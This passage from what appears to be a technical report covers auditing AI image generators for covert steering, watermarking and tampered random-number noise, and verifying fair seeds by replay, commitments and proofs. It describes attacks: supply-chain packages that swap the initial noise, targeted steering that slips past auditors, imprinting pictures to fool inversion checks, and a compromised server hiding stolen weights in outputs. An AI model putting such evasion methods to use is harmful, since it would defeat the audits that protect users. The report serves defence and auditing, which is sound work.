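The number of pictures needed grows with the inverse square of the shift, so a shift one-tenth as large requires about a hundred times as many. Anyone with access to a cheap image service could make enough pictures for the first two rows. The last row requires an organisation with a budget, and a provider that doesn't notice or limit hundreds of thousands of identical requests.

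Labelling mistakes increase the number of pictures an auditor needs. If a classifier mislabels 10% of pictures in each direction, a true rise from 50% to 55% appears as a rise to only 54%, and the auditor needs about 1,220 pictures instead of 780. The error rates must also be the same for the provider's pictures and the comparison pictures, because a classifier that works less well on the provider's file format could create a difference where none exists.

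An auditor who doesn't know which trait to look for will test many, and some will seem to shift by chance. With 100 traits, a 5% significance level gives about five false alarms even if the provider is honest. Dividing the level by 100 corrects for this but raises the number of pictures needed from 780 to about 1,870. That increase is modest because the same pictures can be used to test every trait.

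### Why hiding and steering conflict

A noise watermark can be undetectable in the cryptographic sense, but a short proof shows that a provider can't use the same techniques to hide a bias.

Let $f$ be any program that looks at a picture and returns a number between 0 and 1, such as 1 if the doctor is a man and 0 otherwise. A tester requests one picture $x$ for a prompt of their choice, computes $f(x)$, and reports a mark with exactly that probability. The test's chance of reporting a mark is then the average of $f$, so

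$$\Big|\Pr[\text{report}\mid\text{marking}]-\Pr[\text{report}\mid\text{plain}]\Big|=\Big|\mathbb E_{\text{marking}}[f]-\mathbb E_{\text{plain}}[f]\Big|$$

Undetectability means the left side is negligible for every efficient test without the key, so the right side must be negligible too. If no feasible test has an advantage above one in a million, no average that anyone can feasibly measure moves by more than 0.0001 percentage points.

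Researchers usually use this argument to show that watermarks preserve quality, as Gunn and colleagues do for PRC and *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) does for undetectable watermarks in general. The same proof applies whether $f$ measures beauty, gender or political mood, so an undetectable mark can't make the doctors in generated pictures more often male, though it can identify the user who requested a picture.

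A provider could still draw several PRC-marked noises and keep the one it prefers. The mark would remain hidden, but the trait would become more common, and counting the images that have it would reveal the increase just as it would without a mark.

The guarantee has a theoretical gap. Wang and colleagues point out in *Reject and Report* that marked noise is exactly Gaussian only if its signs are truly random, in which case no average of any kind can change. With pseudorandom signs, the guarantee covers only what an efficient program can compute, which leaves open whether a mark could shift something that people notice but no such program can measure. An auditor can still measure any shift that viewers notice consistently by asking people to label the pictures.

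However, selection can also shift a property that only someone with a secret key can measure. Suppose the key assigns each possible picture a random-looking 0 or 1, and the provider generates pictures from two noises and keeps one with a 1 if it can. About 75% of its pictures then have a 1, against 50% by chance, and anyone with the key can detect the difference. The digit is unrelated to what the picture shows, so viewers see the same mix of pictures as before, and the provider has added a hidden mark without steering them.

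### How steering can still escape an audit

The conflict between hiding and steering applies only to requests that the auditor can sample. A provider could behave honestly towards everyone except a chosen group, and an auditor outside that group would find nothing. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, describe a service that gives normal pictures to most users and subtly gloomier or more cheerful ones to users at particular IP addresses. Their attack changes the encoded prompt rather than the noise, but a provider could also target users by choosing their noise.

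They also asked 24 people to compare altered pictures with the originals. When asked which picture someone had tampered with, participants chose the altered one 35.8% of the time and the original 35.7%, and otherwise weren't sure. When asked which picture was more negative, they chose the altered one 67.3% of the time and the original only 8.9%. Participants noticed the effect of the tampering but couldn't tell which picture had been altered, so an auditor should count moods or traits rather than look for suspicious individual pictures.

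This was a laboratory demonstration. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Abdel Magid and colleagues document a real service that deliberately and secretly steered its users. Their results show that deliberate steering is possible and that unintended steering can be large, but not how often either happens.

If the provider picks its targets at random, an auditor can catch it by opening many accounts. Suppose it steers 1% of accounts by keeping the better of two noises for every request. An auditor with 300 accounts has a 95% chance of including at least one target. If the honest share is 50%, testing each account separately with a false alarm rate of one in 10,000 takes about 86 pictures per account, or 25,800 in all, and catches the provider about 91% of the time. If the provider chooses its targets by location, age or browsing history, random new accounts may never qualify, and the auditor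 needs help from real users who fit the criteria.

A provider might also steer on only one day of the month, perhaps just before an election. If the auditor pools the whole month's pictures, the share rises by less than one percentage point, and detecting that takes about 28,000 pictures. Testing each day separately takes only about 60 pictures a day, or 1,800 a month, even after allowing for 30 tests. An auditor who started the day after the election would miss the steering.

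Small samples also make the provider's bias hard to detect. In the worked example, where the share rises from 50% to 55%, the divergence is only 0.005 per picture. Pinsker's inequality, a standard limit on how well any test can tell two distributions apart, then implies that the false alarm rate and the miss rate of a test on 100 pictures must add up to at least about 50%, even if the tester has access to the noise. An ordinary user who has seen 100 pictures therefore has little chance of noticing the bias, although over a million pictures the provider would have added the trait to about 50,000.

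The hardest case for an auditor is a closed model that the provider has steered from the start. A share of 55% doesn't prove steering, because the model might produce the same share from unsteered noise. Comparing accounts or dates doesn't help if the provider treats them all alike. The proof of the conflict assumes that the tester knows how the unsteered generator behaves, but in this case only the company knows that.

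An auditor then needs pictures made from noise the provider hasn't selected. If the provider hands over the weights, the auditor can draw the noise and run the model independently. If the weights must stay secret, the provider could let the auditor submit noise to the live service. The auditor could then compare the resulting pictures with ones made from the provider's own noise, using about 1,560 of each in the worked example. The provider must not be able to tell which requests belong to the test, or it can stop selecting noise while the test runs. If the provider and user drew every seed jointly, the comparison would be less necessary, since the provider could no longer choose the noise alone.

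## How to check the software that supplies the random numbers

If an attacker tampers with the software that generates the initial noise, even an honest provider can make pictures from noise the attacker chose. The usual safety checks cover the model's weights, the users' prompts and the finished pictures, so they can miss the tampering. An auditor has to examine the random number software separately.

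### How a library could replace the noise

An image program usually gets its block of Gaussian numbers from a library that runs in the same program as dozens of other packages. Most of these programs use Python, which lets one package replace another's functions while the program runs. A malicious package can therefore substitute a block that the attacker prepared for fresh noise. The model file stays identical to the official one, and the official library's files on disk can also remain unchanged.

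Attackers have recently got malicious code into AI software through its normal distribution channels. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers used stolen access tokens to publish a malicious version of LiteLLM, a library that connects programs to many language models. A month later, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that attackers had released two malicious versions of the Agent Framework package in about half an hour. In both cases the malicious code stole credentials. These attacks show that malicious code can reach users this way, but not that anyone has used this method to choose an image generator's noise.

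### Testing the claims of DiffusionHijack

*DiffusionHijack* (You, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) simulated such an attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and SDXL, using the official weights. In one version, the tampered library returned the same block of noise every time. In another, it used a generator with a fixed seed, which also fixes any noise the sampler adds during generation.

Each condition covered ten prompts, run ten times each, for a total of 100 trials. The pictures were compared using SSIM, a measure of structural similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures. Under attack, repeated runs of a prompt always scored 1.00. With ordinary noise, the average was 0.18 to 0.19 for the two older models and 0.40 for SDXL. The fixed-seed version still scored 1.00 when the sampler added fresh noise.

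The perfect score only reflects how the sampler works, since anyone who enters the same prompt and seed 100 times gets it without an attack. It shows that the pictures repeat, but not that the attacker controls their content. To control the content, the attacker must guess the prompt in advance and find noise that produces the desired picture with that prompt.

A user can detect the attack by sending the same prompt twice, because the same picture will come back both times. The SSIM score that measures the attack's success would also expose it. The paper calls the attack "inherently undetectable" because it leaves the weights and prompts unchanged and gets past content filters, but this is true only of checks that never examine the noise or compare pictures.

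The evidence on content filters is also weak. Between 98% and 100% of the attacker's pictures passed Stable Diffusion's safety filter, but the attacker can choose noise that produces pictures the filter misses. The paper gives no pass rate for ordinary noise. It also reports a "cosine distance" of 2.2 to 2.6 between the user's prompt and the picture, although a cosine distance can't exceed 2.

When the attacker doesn't know the prompt, the effect is much weaker. The table shows the average SSIM for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at a guidance scale of 7.5. The last column gives the results for a defence that uses random numbers from quantum hardware.

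| Pictures compared | Attacker's noise | Ordinary noise | Quantum noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one prompt | 1.000 | 0.179 | 0.183 |
| "Prompt pairs" | 0.222 | not reported | 0.109 |

Quantum noise scores 0.183 in one test and 0.109 in the other, with the same model and settings, so the tests probably measure different things. The paper doesn't define the prompt pairs, but they are presumably pictures from two different prompts, which would look less alike. If so, 0.222 should be compared with 0.109, not 0.179, and the attacker's noise roughly doubles the similarity.

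The paper does not report a standard deviation for the prompt pairs. In the other test, it was 0.072 for ordinary noise and 0.133 for quantum noise. If the prompt pairs vary by similar amounts, the difference between the averages is 6 to 11 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But that difference is only about 0.9 to 1.6 standard deviations, too small to identify the attack reliably from a single pair.

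By this measure, the attacker's noise makes pictures of two different subjects about as similar as two ordinary pictures of the same subject. This fits the earlier evidence that a seed influences layout across prompts, but the noise falls far short of overriding the prompt. The effect also depends on guidance. At a guidance scale of 1, where the prompt has less influence, the attacker's noise scored 0.279 and quantum noise 0.066.

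### What quantum hardware adds

The defence takes its numbers from a card that measures quantum effects with unpredictable outcomes. With these numbers, repeated runs were no more alike than with ordinary noise. But You's group generated and stored 50 million numbers in advance, then passed each block directly to the model without calling the tampered function. Bypassing that function stops the attack wherever the numbers come from, so a file of ordinary pseudorandom numbers from a clean computer should have worked as well, though the group didn't test one.

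The stored numbers are enough for about 3,050 pictures of 512 × 512 pixels, or about 760 from SDXL. After that, the provider must add new numbers or the noise will repeat. The paper proves that a quantum block has no chance of matching one the attacker prepared, but the proof doesn't cover an attacker who can read or rewrite the stored file.

The paper concedes that the operating system's own random numbers, which draw on unpredictable events such as hardware timing, also stop both versions of the attack. So do the random number instructions built into many processors. The group still prefers quantum hardware, partly because users of a processor's generator have to trust its manufacturer, although the same is true of a quantum card.

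Britain's National Cyber Security Centre sees no general need to switch from classical to quantum random number generators. Its *Quantum networking technologies* (2025) states that classical generators have long met the needs of security and machine learning and still do. It adds that quantum generators may be faster and may allow a failing source to be detected sooner. Speed hardly matters for a picture that needs 16,384 numbers and takes several seconds to make. Detecting a failing source is useful, but it does not protect against software that replaces the numbers afterwards.

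Neither a secure software generator nor a separate random-number card helps if the attacker still controls the program. In *Seed Hijacking of LLM Sampling and Quantum Random Number Defense*, You, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a similar attack to make the language model GPT-2 produce exactly the text they chose in 538 of 540 trials. They acknowledge that a compromised program can return the attacker's numbers even when it is supposed to call a secure software generator. They argue that a separate card is harder to tamper with, which is true, but a compromised program can read the card's numbers and then ignore them.

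### Weaknesses in ordinary libraries

A generator can also be unsafe even if no attacker has tampered with it. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) examined 13 machine learning libraries and found that they choose seeds in very different ways. Keras uses a fixed text string by default, and its TensorFlow version draws a number between 1 and 1 billion. PyTorch normally gets its seed from the operating system but uses the clock on 32-bit Windows. JAX requires the user to supply a seed.

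TensorFlow Federated, which trains models on data from many devices, uses the server's clock to seed noise that is meant to protect users' privacy. An attacker who knows the starting time to within ten seconds has only 10 million possible seeds to try, one for each microsecond. Most of the libraries also don't test whether their random numbers follow the intended distribution.

Many of these weaknesses matter more for training and privacy than for making pictures. But an outsider who can predict a generator's seed can compute the noise, and a fixed default seed can produce repeated pictures even without an attack.

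The group's tool, RNGGuard, analyses a library's source code, without running it, to find every function that draws random numbers directly or through another function. It checks whether each one uses the right generator and distribution and a safely chosen seed. While the program runs, RNGGuard can replace unsafe functions with its own versions. It can also test the numbers in samples of 100 and warn of deviations so large that a properly working generator would produce them less than 1% of the time.

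Prabhu and colleagues tested the tool on model training in PyTorch. It detected a tampered function that drew a network's starting weights from the wrong distribution. Replacing functions increased the time for one pass through the training data from 15 to 22 seconds, and testing the numbers increased it to 132. Image generation would probably slow down much less, because drawing noise takes very little of the total time.

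RNGGuard's replacement functions might undo an attack like DiffusionHijack, but Prabhu's group didn't test this. RNGGuard runs inside the program it protects, so a malicious package could replace RNGGuard's functions. The statistical test would miss the attack, because the attacker's block of noise can be an ordinary Gaussian draw that passes every time it appears.

The test also works poorly for checking the noise behind each picture. With a sample of 100 numbers, it gives a warning only if the share of numbers below some value is off by at least about 16 percentage points. Yet a block of 16,384 numbers contains 163 such samples, so even untampered noise would cause one or two false warnings per picture.

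Larger samples can detect smaller changes, but the choice of test also matters. In *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards*, Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson (2023) tampered with the generator in NumPy, a widely used numerical library. They targeted a method that adds Gaussian noise to a picture many times to certify how much disturbance a classifier can withstand. One version of the attack turned some negative numbers positive by changing a single bit out of 64. Even in its subtlest form, this version exaggerated some certified limits up to 18 times. Their work also contradicts the statement in DiffusionHijack that researchers had ignored the security of these generators.

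The standard tests from NIST, the US standards agency, reliably detected the subtlest form of tampering only in sequences longer than about 100,000 bits. They examine the raw bits, where there are 63 unchanged bits for each changed one. Counting the positive numbers in the finished noise is much more sensitive. If a library turned even one in 20 negative numbers positive, a block of 16,384 numbers would contain about 410 extra positive ones, more than six standard deviations above the expected count.

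### How outsiders recover seeds

An untampered generator can still reveal its seed if there are few enough seeds to try. The search by Mächtle and colleagues needs neither the prompt nor inversion, because the finished latent keeps a trace of the initial noise. Their program encodes the picture, computes the noise for each possible seed and picks the seed whose noise is closest to the latent. They ran three tests:

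| Pictures | Seeds searched | Correct seed found | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 made with Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 100,000 | 100% | 85 seconds |
| 895 from CivitAI | The true seed and 100,000 others | 95% | not reported |
| 50 from CivitAI, with noise drawn on the processor | All $2^{32}$ | 100% | 140 minutes |

The 95% success rate comes from a limited search that always included the true seed. The full search succeeded every time, but only on pictures that the group already knew had noise from the processor's generator. The group suspects that editing or a different generator caused most of the failures.

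An auditor can use this search to look for repeated seeds. Among 1,000 pictures with randomly drawn 32-bit seeds, the chance that any two share a seed is about 0.01%. If the program draws from 100,000 seeds, about five pairs will match by chance, so a repeat is strong evidence of tampering only when the range of possible seeds is large.

Longer seeds make the search impractical. Trying every 64-bit seed would take more than a million years at the full search's speed of about 511,000 seeds per second. The group recommends 256-bit seeds and the cipher ChaCha20, which would still let users reproduce a picture from its seed. Drawing noise this way takes about eight times as long but would add less than 0.3% to the total generation time. PyTorch's existing add-on for secure random numbers doesn't solve the problem, because its seeded mode still uses only 32 bits.

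Hugging Face acknowledged the group's report but planned no immediate change to Diffusers. A change would protect users' seeds, but outside auditors could no longer search for repeats and would need the provider's logs instead.

### Checks to run, and what each can miss

An auditor with access to the provider's computers can start by comparing each installed package's files with the publisher's checksums, which are short codes computed from the files' contents. The auditor also needs to confirm that the running program uses the official function to draw noise, because another package may have replaced that function in memory.

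Checking a release's signature doesn't catch malicious code in an official release. In the LiteLLM attack, according to an account on PyTorch's Korean forum, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), the project's own release system signed and distributed the malicious version, which would have passed a signature check. That version was available on PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, for less than two hours, so waiting a few days before installing updates would have avoided it. Waiting doesn't help if the malicious code goes unnoticed for months.

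Next, the auditor can repeat a request without setting a seed. If the pictures are identical, either the noise has repeated or the service has returned a stored picture. The auditor should rule out a stored picture and a fixed seed in the settings before suspecting an attack.

Two requests may not be enough if the attacker rotates among many blocks. With 10,000 blocks chosen at random, the auditor needs about 118 requests for an even chance of seeing a repeat. If the sampler adds fresh noise, pictures that start from the same block can still differ. The attack may also be active only on certain dates or, if the malicious code can read prompts, only for certain prompts.

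Comparing logged noise avoids some of these problems. The log should record each block as it enters the model. The auditor should compare blocks from before and after the program restarts, because a generator with a fixed seed can produce different blocks during one run and then repeat the same sequence after a restart. The comparison also detects partial copies, since a correlation of 0.1 between two blocks is about 13 standard deviations from the value expected from independent draws. Averaging many blocks can reveal a fainter shared pattern.

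If the log includes the seeds, the auditor can recompute the noise on a clean computer and compare every number with the log. This can expose a keyed watermark that passes all the comparisons between blocks, but not a provider that tried several ordinary seeds and kept its favourite. A compromised program could write a false log. To test for that, the auditor can run the logged noise through a clean copy of the program and check that the result matches the delivered picture.

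Finally, the auditor can draw noise on a separate computer and submit it with a prompt. If the service's picture matches the one a clean copy makes from the same noise and prompt, the service used the submitted noise for that request. If an oddity from earlier pictures still appears with this noise, the model or another part of the program probably causes it.

This test does not check the noise in ordinary requests, and a compromised program could use submitted noise correctly while tampering with the noise it generates itself. A provider could protect ordinary requests by always taking noise from an outside source, but whoever ran that source could then choose the noise, unless the user and provider set each seed jointly.

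## How to verify that the noise was drawn fairly

To show that its noise is fair, a provider must prove that the picture came from the noise it names and that it didn't choose that noise because it liked the result. Publishing the seed can prove where the picture came from, but it doesn't rule out that the provider chose the seed for its result, because a seed picked from a thousand candidates reproduces its picture just as well as one drawn fairly.

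### Replaying the picture

A verifier who has the initial noise, prompt, settings and weights can generate the picture again and compare it with the original. If the sampler adds fresh noise, the verifier also needs the seed for that noise.

In practice the two pictures often differ slightly. Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible by Seed?*, ran six image models, four of them diffusion models, on three types of graphics card. When they repeated a run on the same card in the same way, every pixel matched. But services usually generate several pictures together in a batch, and changing the batch size or the card changed nearly every picture, probably because of small rounding differences.

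The table gives the average structural similarity (SSIM) for the diffusion models at 16-bit precision.

| Model | On another card | In a batch instead of alone |
|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.987 | 0.977 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | 0.970 | 0.875 |
| HiDream-O1 | 0.913 | 1.000 |
| FLUX 3 Klein | 0.699 | 0.999 |

The two HiDream-O1 figures come from different versions of its code. For SDXL, none of 302 pairs matched exactly across cards, although the average pixel value differed by only 1.5 out of 255.

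No single similarity threshold suits every model. A score of 0.987 leaves little doubt for SDXL, because SDXL pictures made from the same prompt but different noise averaged 0.40 in the DiffusionHijack tests. An average of 0.699 is harder to interpret. The verifier should also generate pictures from other seeds to see how similar a picture from the wrong seed can look.

Even with the seed fixed, a dishonest provider could exploit numerical variation by running the request on several cards and at several batch sizes, then delivering the version it prefers. For SDXL the versions would be almost identical, but in one Qwen-Image test batching turned diagonal stripes into a crosshatch. The provider should therefore state the card, precision and batch size in advance. Generating each picture alone removes the effect of batching but uses the hardware less efficiently. Conde and colleagues describe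 batch-invariant generation for image models as an open problem.

Language models have the same difficulty. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) compares a provider's text with a trusted reference run on the same seed and checks whether the differences exceed ordinary numerical noise. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of check to limit how much stolen data a compromised server could hide in its answers. For one model, the check reduced that amount to less than 0.5% of the information sent. A similar measurement for image models would show how much a provider could alter within the tolerance that replay needs.

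### Checking by inversion

A verifier can also invert the picture to recover its noise, then compare the signs of that noise with those computed from the claimed seed. In the experiments in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, 7.4% of the recovered signs were wrong. The watermark deliberately flips some signs, which accounts for nearly two percentage points of that, so inversion itself got about 6% of the signs wrong.

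At that rate, the right seed agrees with the recovered noise at about 94% of the 16,384 positions, or 15,400. A wrong seed agrees at about 8,192, with a standard deviation of 64. The gap is

$$\frac{(0.94-0.50)\times 16{,}384}{64}\approx 113\ \text{standard deviations}$$

The best accidental match among all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds would agree in sign at only about 52% of positions, so the check tolerates poor inversion. If a verifier used an unrelated model and got 38% of the signs wrong, the right seed would still agree at 62% of positions, about 31 standard deviations above chance.

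This is strong evidence that the picture was generated from the claimed noise, or something close to it. But if the verifier accepts any agreement above 90%, the provider could flip about 4.5% of the signs (some 745) before generating the picture and still pass on average. That may well be enough to steer the picture. A test that compares only signs also can't detect changes to the sizes of the numbers.

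A provider could cheat more directly by choosing any picture it liked and imprinting it, which means altering the picture until inversion recovers the noise from an honest seed. Rinberg and colleagues raise a similar objection to checks that compare a language model's internal values. A provider can write any text, compute the matching values afterwards and pass, so the check proves only that someone could reconstruct the values. A verifier who has the weights should therefore replay the generation from the seed as well as inverting the picture.

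If someone has edited the picture, the verifier can compare it with the replay in latent space. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Proof-of-Authorship for Diffusion-based AI Generated Content*, encode both pictures, multiply their matching latent values and average the products. They then generate pictures from the same prompt with fresh noise to estimate how often such a picture would score as high by chance. On Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL, they could put that chance at $2^{-50}$ or lower after JPEG compression, added noise and other changes.

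Checking such a tiny probability directly would take more than $10^{15}$ pictures. Their method needs about 8,300 because it assumes that high scores become rarer at a certain rate. They give good reasons for this assumption, but 8,300 pictures are too few to confirm that it holds for scores this rare.

### Why a published seed leaves room for selection

Suppose half the pictures for some prompt have a trait the provider wants. If the provider tries ten seeds for each picture and publishes one that gives the trait whenever it can, 99.9% of its pictures will have the trait, and all of them will pass both replay and inversion. The provider may have an innocent reason to choose among seeds, since *Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* found large differences in quality between them.

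Computing the seed with a public hash function helps somewhat. It scrambles its input into a fixed-length number, and nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output. Lee and colleagues compute the seed from the author's identity, the settings, the encoded prompt and some free random bits. A provider who follows this rule can't optimize a block of noise first and then find a seed for it.

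An attacker can still try different random bits. Lee and colleagues prove that if one random try succeeds with probability $p$, an attacker who makes $Q$ tries succeeds with probability at most $Qp$, plus a negligible amount. With $p=2^{-50}$, a billion tries have at most about a one in a million chance of success, so the bound protects well against someone trying to reproduce a particular picture. With $p=\tfrac12$, the bound reaches 100% after two tries, so it gives no protection against steering. The design is meant to prove authorship, and authors are free to try as many seeds as they like.

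A provider can also easily find faint triggers this way. At the speed of the seed search by Mächtle and colleagues, finding a seed whose noise carries a trigger of length 4 would typically take less than a tenth of a second.

Removing the free bits would make the seed depend only on the request, leaving the provider nothing to vary. But anyone could then predict the noise, so a user could add spaces to a prompt until its noise set off a trigger. Repeating a request would also always give the same picture.

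### Drawing the seed together

Manuel Blum solved the underlying problem in *Coin Flipping by Telephone* (1981), which shows how two people who don't trust each other can toss a coin without meeting. The main tool is a commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. *Fingerprinting Image-to-Image Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) uses one to verify who owns a model, and describes the two essential properties of a commitment, which hides its contents from the receiver and binds the sender, who can't change them later.

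For an image service, the procedure could work like this:

1. The provider draws a random 256-bit secret $s$ and a random string $h$. It sends the user the commitment $c=H(s,h)$, where $H$ is a hash function, along with a request number, the model version and the settings.
2. The user draws a random 256-bit number $u$ and sends it with the prompt.
3. The provider combines the two numbers bit by bit into the seed $k=s\oplus u$, where each bit of $k$ is 1 if the matching bits of $s$ and $u$ differ.
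4. It expands $k$ into noise with a published generator, makes the picture, and delivers it together with $s$ and $h$.
5. The user checks that $H(s,h)=c$, recomputes the noise, and checks the picture against it.

If $u$ is random, all $2^{256}$ values of $k$ are equally likely, whatever $s$ is. The provider commits to $s$ before seeing $u$, and the commitment hides $s$ from the user, so neither can adapt their value to the other's. The seed is therefore random if either of them draws honestly. The generator should use all 256 bits, because a 32-bit seed would let outsiders recover the noise from the picture.

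A provider can send fewer messages by committing once for a whole period. *Auditing Privacy in Multi-Tenant RAG under Account Collusion* (2026) does this for noise that protects private documents in a text search system. The provider publishes a hash of a secret seed before the audit begins, so it can't pick more convenient noise later. If it already knew the audit's requests, it could still try many seeds before committing. The user can prevent this by sending a fresh number with each request.

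Verifiable random functions, which Silvio Micali, Michael Rabin and Salil Vadhan introduced in 1999, replace the separate commitments with one key pair. The provider publishes one key and keeps the other secret. For each request, it computes a random-looking number from the secret key, the request number and the user's number, and attaches a short proof (80 bytes in one standard version). Anyone with the public key can confirm that the number is the only valid result for that input.

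A third party may not trust a draw that relies on a user's number, because the user could be working with the provider. A public beacon, which publishes fresh random numbers on a schedule, can supply the number instead. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) describes a procedure from the US standards agency's beacon project. Someone publishes a statement $S$, waits for a later beacon value $R$, and uses $H(S\,\|\,R)$, the hash of the two joined together, as the seed. An image service could publish a hash of its waiting requests as $S$. It would have to do so before $R$ appears, because otherwise it could try many versions of the list until one produced a seed it wanted.

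The order of contributions also matters when several parties take part. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking language models, waits until every party has posted a commitment, then hashes all the commitments into one seed. Unless another rule prevents it, the last party to post could prepare many commitments, compute the seed each would give, and post the one whose seed it prefers. In Blum's approach, the user contributes last but can't compute the seed without the provider's secret.

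### If the provider stops halfway

A joint draw still lets the provider reject a picture it dislikes. Once it has the user's number, it can make the picture before revealing its secret, then report a technical fault and ask the user to start again. If half of all pictures have a trait the provider wants, one such retry raises that share to 75%, the same as if the provider had kept the better of two noises.

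Richard Cleve proved in 1986 that no two-party protocol with a fixed number of messages can remove this advantage completely. A service can make the advantage much less useful by requiring every retry to use the original $s$ and $u$. The provider then gains only if the user gives up.

If the provider publishes numbered commitments in a log it can't rewrite, anyone can also see which secrets it never revealed and count these failures. If they occur in at most 1% of requests, at least 99% of requests received the first picture drawn, so selection can't have shifted the share of any trait by more than one percentage point. The provider could still concentrate its failures on a few people, so the log should let an auditor compare groups of users.

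### Checking without publishing the weights

Most users can't replay a picture because they don't have the weights, but an auditor could do it for a random sample. *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses this approach to check companies that fine-tune models for others. The provider seals a record of every step, and only then does a random draw decide which steps the auditor will replay. If $k$ of the $N$ records would fail a replay and the auditor checks $n$ of them, the chance of catching at least one is

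$$1-\prod_{j=0}^{n-1}\frac{N-k-j}{N-j}$$

For a service that makes a million pictures, 300 replays give a 95% chance of catching the provider if 1% of the records are false. If only 0.1% are false, the same chance requires 3,000 replays. The records must include both parties' shares of the seed, because otherwise a picture made from a seed the provider picked would pass.

A zero-knowledge proof would let the provider keep its weights secret from the auditor too. The provider commits to its weights, then proves that they turned the given noise and prompt into the picture. Such proofs use whole-number arithmetic, which gives the same result on every machine and so avoids the rounding problem. But the provider then has to deliver the picture made by the whole-number version of the model, or show that the ordinary version's picture is close enough to it.

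*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) reports that producing a proof for SDXL took 68,950 seconds, or about 19 hours, on a server with 64 threads and 4 terabytes of memory. The proof was 146 megabytes and took 17 minutes to check. The test used a toy input, with a one-token prompt and a latent of 64 numbers instead of the usual 65,536.

The figure also seems to cover only one pass through the denoising network, which accounted for 44,127 seconds of the proving time. A picture made in 30 steps with guidance needs 60 passes. If each pass took as long to prove, proving the denoising alone would take about a month, even at toy size.

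*ZK-WAGON* (Ramakrishnan, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) applies zero-knowledge proofs to Stable Diffusion 2.1 but proves only selected layers to reduce the work. For diffusion models, the selected layer is in the autoencoder, so the proof doesn't connect the initial noise to the picture. The paper gives no proving times.

Proofs for language models are faster but still slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an existing system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method takes milliseconds because it reveals values along a path through the network instead of proving every operation. Adding processors doesn't necessarily speed up full proofs. *zkComposer* (2026) found that another system, zkGPT, stopped getting faster beyond 16 threads on a machine with 192 cores.

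*IMMACULATE* (2026) reduces the work of verifying language models by checking only randomly chosen requests. Even with this sampling, full proofs for images would take too long, since 300 proofs at the speed ZKTorch reached on a toy-size example would keep one server busy for about eight months.

Hardware attestation takes less computation because the model runs normally. A processor with a protected area loads the program and uses a key built into the chip to sign a hash of what it loaded. The verifier can then confirm which program and weights produced the picture, provided the manufacturer is trustworthy and nobody has broken into the chip. Attestation alone doesn't stop a provider from running the approved program ten times and delivering the picture it prefers with a valid signature, so the program must also accept only one jointly drawn seed per request.

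For now, the most practical approach is to combine a joint seed with replay by an auditor. The joint seed needs only a few hashes and short messages, and the auditor can check a small sample. Users with a related open model can also invert their own pictures, though this check is easier for the provider to cheat.

### Fair noise and secret marks

If the user can recompute every number in the noise, the provider can't add a secret mark to it, because the mark would make the noise depend on a key the user doesn't have and the user's check would fail. If the user can check only part of the noise, the provider can mark the rest but can also use it to steer the output. With the PRC watermark, for example, the user could verify the sizes of the numbers while the provider's code set their signs, but the provider would then have 16,384 signs to choose, which is enough for steering.

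A joint draw protects users from steering, but they need separate protection against tracing, even when the noise is fully checkable. A provider that keeps a log of seeds can invert a picture it finds online and compare the result with each entry. The right seed stands out by about 113 standard deviations, so the log can identify the user as reliably as a watermark could.

A provider that wants to recognise its pictures without such a log could use a pseudorandom code with a public encoding key. The joint seed would determine the code's random input, its deliberate errors and the sizes of the noise values. Anyone could recompute the noise from the seed and the public key, but only the holder of the secret parity checks could detect the mark in a picture without using the seed. Users would know about the mark and would need assurance that the provider generated the key honestly.

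In principle, this gives both a fair draw and a private detector. But once the encoding key is public, someone could use the attacks in *Cryptanalysis of LDPC-Based Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* to find some of the secret checks.

Alternatively, a trusted auditor can hold the watermark key. The provider commits to the key in advance. For each sampled request, the auditor recomputes the noise from the key and the joint seed, and the user sees only the verdict. *VOW* (2026) uses a similar arrangement for text, in which a service holds the key and answers detection requests. Because this service may cheat, its answers must agree with a published commitment to the key.

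Marks that depend on the picture's content, such as Tripwire-WM by Wang and colleagues, add a step to verification because the provider makes a draft first. The auditor would have to replay the draft as well, and the joint seed would have to fix the noise for both the draft and the final picture.

| Arrangement | Who can check the draw | Who can recognise the picture later | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
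| Public noise with a seed log | The user | Anyone who has the seed | The provider must store every seed |
| Public encoding key | The user | Holder of the secret checks | Known attacks can find some of the checks |
| Auditor holds the key | The auditor | Provider and auditor | Users must trust the auditor |
| Mark added to the finished picture | The user | Depends on the mark | The user must also check what was added |

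If a provider mainly wants to label its output as artificial, marking the finished picture is simplest, and the noise can be completely open. The auditor for secret noise marks makes more sense when the provider has a strong reason to keep the mark in the noise, such as better resistance to editing.

### Rules and practice in late 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way, so that others can detect it as artificial. The method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. Under the Act's original timetable, this duty applies from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving systems already on the market more time, so an auditor of an older service should check which date applies.

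Under the first draft of the accompanying voluntary code of practice, from December 2025, providers would combine digitally signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark and offer a free way to detect it. That watermark could be a noise watermark, but neither the article nor the draft requires it to be.

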